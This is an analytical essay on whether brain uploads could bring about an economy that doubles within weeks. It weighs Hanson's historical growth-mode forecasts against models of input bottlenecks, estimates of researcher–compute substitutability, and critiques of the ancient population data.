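Six years later Hanson published an essay suggesting that the world economy might start doubling every week or two within the century, with uploads as a likely cause. Finney (2004) forwarded it to the Extropians' successor list in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. He wondered how Hanson could reconcile this with his earlier doubts that one technology could bring about a new mode of economic growth.

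Hanson doesn't seem to have answered him there. His other writings suggest the following answer, which is a reconstruction.

Uploads would pass the 1998 test because labour is part of almost every investment. In the essay that Finney forwarded, Hanson wrote that new energy sources or space colonies could hardly transform growth, because people spend only a small part of their income on energy and land. Labour receives 70% of world income, so cheaper labour would raise the return on the worst project as well as the best. Copying would also remove the shortage of trained professionals that had held computers back. In *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, Hanson (1998) had already called this his "best shot so far" at explaining a future jump in growth. He wrote that the slow growth of the labour force limits the economy now, and that uploads or artificial intelligences would remove that limit.

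The two forecasts also concern different things. The 1998 conditions are for fast growth in consumption per person while population grows less than twice as fast as it did in 1998. The later forecast is about total wealth, which a large number of copies could increase even if each of them stayed poor.

This answer explains why uploads could succeed where computers didn't, but it relies on labour's present share of income, which is high while workers are scarce. If the other inputs stayed fixed and the elasticity of substitution between them and labour (σ) were 0.5, unlimited labour would raise output to at most 3.3 times its current level. Growth could continue only if the extra workers also produced more of the other inputs. Early uploads without good bodies also couldn't do all the work that earns labour its 70% share.

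### Weak links

Economists have recently argued about these limits for artificial intelligence. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat output as the result of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the tasks done worst, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. They set σ, which measures how easily tasks can replace one another, at 0.3 because most studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values should be higher than σ, since firms can also change which tasks they give to machines.

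Computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen.

Jones and Tonetti used the formula for unlimited thinking to calculate how much output would rise if machines did all cognitive work with infinite productivity. Assuming that such work accounts for a third of output, they found that output would rise by only 18% with σ at 0.3 and by 50% with σ at 0.5. The calculation leaves out any additional investment or research, but it gives an idea of the immediate gain from uploads that could think but not lift or build.

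Jones and Tonetti then simulated growth in an economy where automation also speeds up research. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have in American business as a whole. Growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. In the other, machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes become infinite around 2060 if machines can eventually do every task.

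The slower version depends on an uncertain measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic". If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their assumption about the pace of future automation is also open to dispute. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner.

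The weak links in this model are the tasks that only people can do well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. An uploaded mathematician could decide that too. Uploads with good bodies could also rewire a house or run a kindergarten, unless customers insisted on a human. Jones and Tonetti expect both jobs to remain human for decades. An economy of such uploads would resemble their case of full automation, in which growth explodes. Its weak links would be things that no worker can supply, which their model of tasks leaves out.

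### Can researchers replace experiments?

σ is harder to measure for research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it at four companies that develop artificial intelligence, where most experiments are programs run on computers. More researchers might replace some of that computing by choosing and designing experiments better. But ideas eventually need testing, and the decisive tests may require a lot of computing.

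Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, wages rose and computing became much cheaper. The companies increased their research computing per employee proportionally more than the price of computing fell relative to wages, which gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 2.6. On this estimate, researchers and computing can easily replace each other.

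But the largest models also grew, and an experiment has to grow with them to show what happens at full size. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of units of computing, they found that each experiment had become more expensive, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

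The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training at only one company in one year, and assumed the same ratio everywhere. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Which estimate is right matters because, with σ below 1 and computing fixed, better software can cause runaway growth only if the spillover parameter φ is above 1. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough to cause it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on computing as mixed.

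Uploads that worked on their own software would be in a better position. The second estimate is low because artificial intelligence models keep getting bigger, which makes full-sized tests more expensive, but a brain stays the same size. Each time uploaded engineers found a way to run a simulated brain with less computing, they could run more whole-brain tests on the same machines. This would help until they could find no more ways to reduce the computing. An uploaded chemist would get no such help, because a simpler brain model wouldn't make her reactions any cheaper.

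Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strongly each improvement in artificial intelligence speeds up the next. They measure capability with an index of test results, and calculate that a rise of one point must make research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports imply a gain of about 9% per point since programs that write code on their own arrived. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and note that the figure has been rising.

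Their 9% measures how much a tool helps human researchers, so it is a poor guide to uploads, which would be researchers themselves. Their list of possible bottlenecks is more useful: human labour, training data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running the finished system. Uploads would supply the labour and would already be trained. They would still need computing power to think and to run experiments, and the two uses would often have to share processors.

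### Building more laboratories

The usual reply to worries about bottlenecks is that cheap minds would work on removing them. When one input lags behind, its share of total costs grows, so people can make more money by finding a way to produce or replace it. This may explain Hanson's observation that many different costs have fallen at similar rates.

The earlier example assumed that laboratory time kept its old price, but much of that price pays for the work of builders, instrument makers and technicians. If labour makes up 70% of the cost of laboratory time, and all of that labour becomes a thousand times cheaper, then with σ at 0.5 throughout, laboratory time costs about a tenth as much as before. The same budget then buys 32 times as much research as before, instead of 3.8 times. This assumes that uploads or robots can do physical work, and that the things labour can't produce don't become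 more expensive as laboratories multiply.

Cheap researchers could also find ways round a scarce input. A chemist whose time costs almost nothing can spend a month choosing between two reactions instead of trying both, or looking for a smaller test that answers the same question. Estimates of σ from past behaviour may therefore be too low for a world where thinking is cheap. But the chemist still has to check each shortcut against the full experiment before relying on it.

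The reply works better for some inputs than for others. Ordinary equipment is the easiest case, because factories can make more microscopes and reactors if somebody pays for the materials and labor.

Computer chips take longer, because manufacturers first have to build the factories. Suppose each unit of factories can produce *k* new units a year, and a new one takes τ years to start work. In steady growth, the factories that open today reflect the smaller economy that ordered them, so the growth rate *g* satisfies

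*g* = *k* × e^(−*g*τ).

If *k* is 1 and there is no delay, the stock grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year. A two-year delay reduces this to 43%. With that delay, making factories ten times as productive would raise the rate only to 110%. Shortening the delay to one year at the original productivity would raise it to 57%. Uploaded engineers could plan faster and supervise building work day and night, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set.

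Energy could be a serious limit for detailed brain models. Assume that a processor uses one kilowatt, including cooling, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An upload that needs 20,000 processors, as in Schons's estimate, would then use $1,600 of electricity an hour. Even with free chips, it would cost far more than the chemist at $75 an hour. To close that gap, chip designers would have to cut the energy per operation to about a twentieth, or modellers would have to find a simpler brain model that works. A thousand such uploads would use 20 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. If one processor per upload were enough, electricity would cost 8 cents an hour and would hardly matter.

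Cheaper power stations might also help less than expected. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that consumers pay mostly for the transport of electricity, so even free generation would have only a minor effect at first. Owners of uploads could avoid some of the transport cost by putting their computers next to the power stations.

Nobody can make more land on Earth, although uploads would need little of it for themselves. Natural resources receive around 5% of income in the models discussed earlier. If σ is 1, they barely hold back growth because their share is so small. If σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its present level, however much labour and capital the economy adds. Owners of natural resources would receive half of all income once output had grown tenfold. If σ is 0.3, the limit is 3.6 times present output. To raise these limits, inventors would have to keep finding ways to use resources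 more efficiently. But growing to 20 times the present size takes more than four doublings, so an economy could grow very fast for some years before it came close to that limit.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) adds that limited consumption could hold back growth. Machines might make far more than people have the time or desire to use, and investors would then stop building machines. This is less of a problem with uploads, because each copy is a consumer as well as a worker and has its own time to use what is made. But a poor upload would spend most of its wages on computing and power, so demand would shift towards inputs that are already scarce.

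Calendar time is the hardest input to replace. Some tests have to follow one another within a project, and some single tests are slow in themselves. To learn whether a treatment still works after five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years. If a new generation of drugs takes three years of thinking and seven years of trials, instant thinking would shorten the cycle from ten years to seven, so new generations would arrive about 1.4 times as fast. Researchers could try many more drugs in each generation and might find an early sign that predicts the five-year result, though they would have to wait the five years at least once to confirm it.

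Regulation can slow research and the use of its results even when every physical input is plentiful. Hanson included legal decisions and regulatory approval among his bottlenecks in 1998, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that political limits could substantially delay the use of artificial intelligence after it becomes technically capable. Uploaded officials could clear a backlog of applications in days if the law allowed them to decide, but they could do little about a rule that requires years of safety data or the judgement of a human committee. Laboratories might move to countries with looser rules, but a company would still have to satisfy the regulators in each country where it wanted to sell a drug.

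## How large the acceleration might be: the historical record

Growth models give different estimates of how fast an economy of uploads would grow because they rest on different assumptions about what will stay scarce. Hanson also tried to estimate the speed from past accelerations in growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he divided the last two million years into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate, and estimated how fast a fourth era would grow if it followed the same pattern. He revised the paper several times in 2000, and by the end of that year his estimate of the next era's doubling time had fallen from years to days.

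### Output since two million BC

Economists have direct estimates of world product for only the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long extended the series backwards using population estimates. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people produced roughly twice as much. De Long refined his estimates by assuming that output per person was slightly higher when the population was growing faster.

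De Long's population figures for the time before 10,000 BC came from a single 1960 article. Hanson replaced them with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC. His series has 54 data points, but only these two cover the time before 10,000 BC, which is more than 99% of the period the series covers.

If output grows at a steady rate throughout an era, it follows an exponential curve. Hanson first joined the eras by adding such curves together. A fast-growing curve that starts very low makes no visible difference to the total for a long time, then overtakes the others. He needed four curves to fit the data, one more than the number of eras. The extra curve doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903. It seemed only to make the industrial revolution gradual enough to fit the data.

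Hanson then tried a formula that lets each transition be gradual or sudden:

*C* = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the curve for the old era, *y* is the curve for the new one, and *a* sets how abruptly the economy changes from one to the other. If *a* is 1, the formula adds the curves. A larger *a* makes the switch more sudden, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. The best fit needed only three curves, with an *a* of 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry.

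| Era | Doubling time with four curves | Doubling time with three curves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unexplained step | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The average error was 1.8% with four curves and 1.7% with three, so the two models fit the data almost equally well. They differ most on the present era. Hal Finney doubted that industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson replied in March 2000 that the transition from farming to industry was only about half complete, so the economy was growing at only half its eventual rate. He said this was consistent with the 15-year doubling time of the previous half century.

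### From three eras to a fourth

Hanson based his forecast on the version with three curves, which he preferred. He also included an earlier era, in which the size of the largest animal brains doubled about every 34 million years. Hunters doubled their numbers about 150 times as fast as that, farming grew nearly 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry grew about 145 times as fast as farming. If the next era speeds up by one of these factors, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

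Hanson estimated when the new era might begin by counting how many times output doubled in each era. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, before he wrote. If it lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, it would end in 2072. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that a new era was likely within a century.

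The change could be very sudden. In Hanson's illustration, growth first speeds up noticeably in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years.

Hanson called the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks "remarkably precise", but three speed-ups can't justify that much precision. Suppose every speed-up really is an independent draw from the same distribution. The chance that the next one falls between the smallest and largest of *n* earlier ones is

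(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1).

If the next speed-up and the three earlier ones are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the next one falls within the range of the earlier ones is one half. But one of the three relies on growth in brain size, which isn't economic output, as Hanson acknowledged. Without it, only two speed-ups remain and the chance drops to one third.

Hanson checked his method by fitting the curves to data that ended in 1900. The four-curve version predicted 35-fold growth in output over the next century, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The three-curve version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. But the industrial era was well under way by 1900, so the check doesn't show whether the method can predict an era that hasn't started.

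A harder test is to apply the method as someone might have in 1700. She would know that farming output doubled every 909 years, and that the two earlier speed-ups were about 150-fold and 250-fold. She would predict a new era in which output doubled every four to six years, which is faster than the 15 years later observed but not absurd. But if she expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting, she would date the change to about the year 3200. Hanson also found that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

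### From years to days

The forecast changed a good deal between versions of the paper. In June 1998, Hanson (1998) announced the paper to a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, giving a wide range of doubling times. In March 2000, Hanson (2000) told the same list about a revision in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, and the range had narrowed to weeks. In the December 2000 version, Hanson mentions days but writes that the history only "weakly suggests" this.

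| Version | When the next era might begin | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | within about 50 years | one month to four years |
| September 1998 | around 2025 | one to two years |
| March 2000 | within a century | weeks |
| May 2000 | within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | within a century | days |

Most of the difference between the 1998 and 2000 forecasts probably comes from the number of curves. Four curves split the industrial revolution into two modest accelerations, one about 15-fold and one about fourfold. If the next acceleration is like one of those, the economy will double every one to four years. Three curves combine the two steps into one large acceleration, which eliminates the slower forecasts. The forecast of doubling within weeks therefore depends on choosing three curves over four, although both fit the past almost equally well.

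World product grew more slowly between 2000 and 2019 than either version of the model implies. The version with three curves implies growth of about 2.7-fold, as the economy approached a six-year doubling time, and the version with four implies about 2.4-fold. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world product only doubled. So the economy has yet to approach the doubling time of 6.3 years from which Hanson calculated a future doubling time of weeks.

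### The projection for 2025

Hanson used the September 1998 estimate in his paper on machine intelligence to defend the 45% growth rate. He wrote that a projection of historical trends gave a median prediction that the economy would shift to doubling every one to two years around 2025. He acknowledged that readers might want to dismiss such a rate out of hand and that the uncertainties were large.

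An economy that doubles in one to two years grows by 41 to 100% a year. World output grew by roughly 3% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about 23 years.

A median leaves half the probability for later dates, so this miss alone doesn't refute the idea of growth eras. But it does weaken Hanson's use of the projection to make very fast growth seem less surprising. In his essay that year on what explosive growth would require, Hanson used a different method and expected such growth in about a century and a half, more than a hundred years later than the projection. So far the later date looks better.

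The missed forecast is weak evidence about uploads, because nobody has made one. Hanson remarked that 2025 was also roughly when cheap computers were expected to match the power of the human brain. If that takes 10¹⁵ instructions per second, as he assumed in 1994, a single graphics processor can now do it, but world growth hasn't jumped. Affordable hardware was evidently not enough, as we would expect if growth depends on what the hardware can run.

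After 1998, Hanson's forecasts predicted faster growth at later dates, which made them harder to test. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicted that "within a century or so" the economy would switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the switch would take no more than five years. A commenter objected that this was not much of a prediction, because a jump in growth in 2130 would prove Hanson right only after most of his readers had died.

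### How uploads became the proposed cause

On the mailing list in 1998, Hanson suggested uploads or artificial intelligences as an explanation for a future jump in growth. The May 2000 version of the paper refers more generally to computers that replace human labour, and to nanotechnology, but doesn't mention uploads. In 2004 he named uploads as a likely cause of an economy that doubles every week or two.

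Hanson argued this most fully in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He repeated his 2004 argument that only a replacement for human labour would affect enough of the economy. He added that even advanced nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, which accounted for less than 10% of American output.

Many kinds of machines might do that, but Hanson thought copying the brain offered the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century. He estimated that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

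He expected the economy to grow 60 to 250 times as fast in the next era as it does now, with output doubling every week to a month. These figures don't quite match, since dividing his present doubling time of 15 years by 250 and 60 gives about three weeks and three months. Starting instead from the fitted curve's doubling time of 6.3 years, which the article doesn't mention, gives a range close to his.

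Hanson also gave three economic reasons for fast growth, all of which appear in his earlier growth models. The first was the quick supply of machine workers, which he thought "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". The other two were the falling cost of computers and their faster improvement as people used more of them and spent more on developing them.

Only the last of these reasons involves discovery. Hanson wrote in the same article that most small improvements come from the people who build and use things, so he wasn't thinking mainly of laboratories. His 1996 argument that cheap copies of trained minds would make research cheaper therefore plays little part in the 2008 estimate.

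The three reasons also don't explain a doubling time of a month. If today's growth rate quadrupled, output would double in a little under four years. In Hanson's model of a machine economy, which combines a quick supply of workers with falling computer prices, output doubles in 18 months. Growth would have to be another 18 times faster to cut that to one month. Faster innovation might account for some of the difference, but Hanson didn't estimate how much. The figure of a month or less comes from the historical pattern.

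In *The Age of Em*, Hanson still expected output to double in about a month or a few weeks. If growth is this fast mainly because factories can make workers quickly, as he suggested in his 2012 talk, the time it takes to build a factory becomes critical. Suppose chip factories take two years to build and the economy doubles every month. A factory opening today would have been ordered when the economy was about 17 million times smaller. To keep up, builders would have to finish new factories within weeks.

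### One smooth curve instead of three eras

Other researchers see no separate eras in the same history. They think growth has sped up continuously as the economy has grown, according to the equation

*g* = *s* × *Y*ᴮ

where *g* is the growth rate, *Y* is output or population, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is above zero, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures and got Friday, 13 November 2026. Women instead began having fewer children. The world average fell from about five per woman in the early 1950s to two and a half in the late 2010s.

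Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that an epidemic or a bad climate can delay growth for centuries, and fitted it to world product since 10,000 BC. He estimates *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that each doubling raises it by 40 to 70%. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted the date as a change to a different kind of growth.

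Roodman takes the result to mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could accelerate greatly or collapse. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite.

The smooth curve also fits recent growth poorly. Ignoring random shocks, output that reaches infinity in 2047 would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year already in 2019, whereas doubling between 2000 and 2019 takes only about 3.7% a year. In 2000, Hanson compared his own curves with a simple smooth one that reached infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10%, but it had fewer constants to adjust and did not allow for random shocks.

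Roodman objects that Hanson's version, by adding curves together, implies that farming and industry were already growing among our ancestors two million years ago but were too small to notice. He also points out that if accelerations keep coming, Hanson's eras lead to infinity as well. After an era that doubles every two weeks, another 150-fold acceleration would bring one that doubles every two hours or so. Hanson had already considered this in his paper, where he thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series of eras and expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

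### Figures that nobody can check

Both readings depend on ancient population figures that may be little better than guesses. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the usual estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. De Long also used figures from that book, and Hanson relied on De Long's. The book's compilers sometimes inferred a region's population from how well they thought its economy was doing, so growth estimates based on their figures may partly reflect their opinions.

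Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for the smooth curve. He found good evidence that growth accelerated around the industrial revolution, but almost none that this continued an older trend. A single large change fitted the evidence at least as well as the curve. He concluded that there was less reason to expect another acceleration than others had supposed. His findings also give Hanson's account little support, because one well-documented change can't establish a pattern.

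In a reply to Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too uncertain to support conclusions about growth, since a 50% error in the population of AD 1 would be enough to undermine them. But he still preferred the smooth curve. A model with three separate eras has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the data much better, but he thought it fit very badly after 1500, when the data improve. He suspected that people took separate eras seriously mainly because they were used to hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

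Hanson conceded that the data on early eras are "pretty poor" and proposed to test his model against archaeology instead. If farming began as gradually as industry did, growth should have sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited stone-tipped spears found in South Africa that were 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages.

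These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution, but a smooth curve would predict gradual change too. They are also a problem for the paper, whose fitted curves show farming starting much more abruptly than industry.

Even with better data, the idea that each era has a fixed doubling time may not hold. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence from many countries and periods that productivity rises by similar amounts each year, not by similar percentages, so each doubling takes longer than the last. World product also depends on population and capital, so it could still grow by a steady percentage for a time. But if the industrial era has no fixed doubling time, Hanson cannot divide it by 150 to estimate the next era's.

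### What the pattern leaves out

Output figures don't show why output grew. Hanson's curves would look the same whether the next acceleration came from uploads, artificial intelligence or something nobody has thought of. Roodman, who studied much of the same history, thought artificial intelligence was the most plausible cause of a large increase.

Hanson had difficulty identifying the cause of even the current industrial era. He reasoned that industry must have started as a small part of the old economy, and that this part was already growing at the new rate, so he looked for things that had doubled every 6 to 15 years before the rest of the economy did. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The number of American engineers had doubled every ten years, and the number of important discoveries every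 twenty. He concluded, "though only weakly", that networks of scientific specialists might be what set industry apart from farming.

If that is right, it supports the view that knowledge drives growth, and uploaded researchers might then matter a great deal. But the match is loose, and many other things grew quickly at the same time. A growing economy can also pay for more journals and engineers, so industrial growth may have caused some of the increase in both.

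Applying the same method to the next era means looking for something that already doubles every few weeks. Hanson's best candidate in 2000 was computer hardware, which doubled every one to two years. That rate matches his projection for 2025 but is far too slow for his later ones.

A new era of faster growth is still possible even if no faster-growing sector is visible today. A sector that doubled every two weeks would need only 20 doublings, or 40 weeks, to grow from a millionth of the economy to the size of everything else combined. It would not show up in annual statistics until the change was almost complete.
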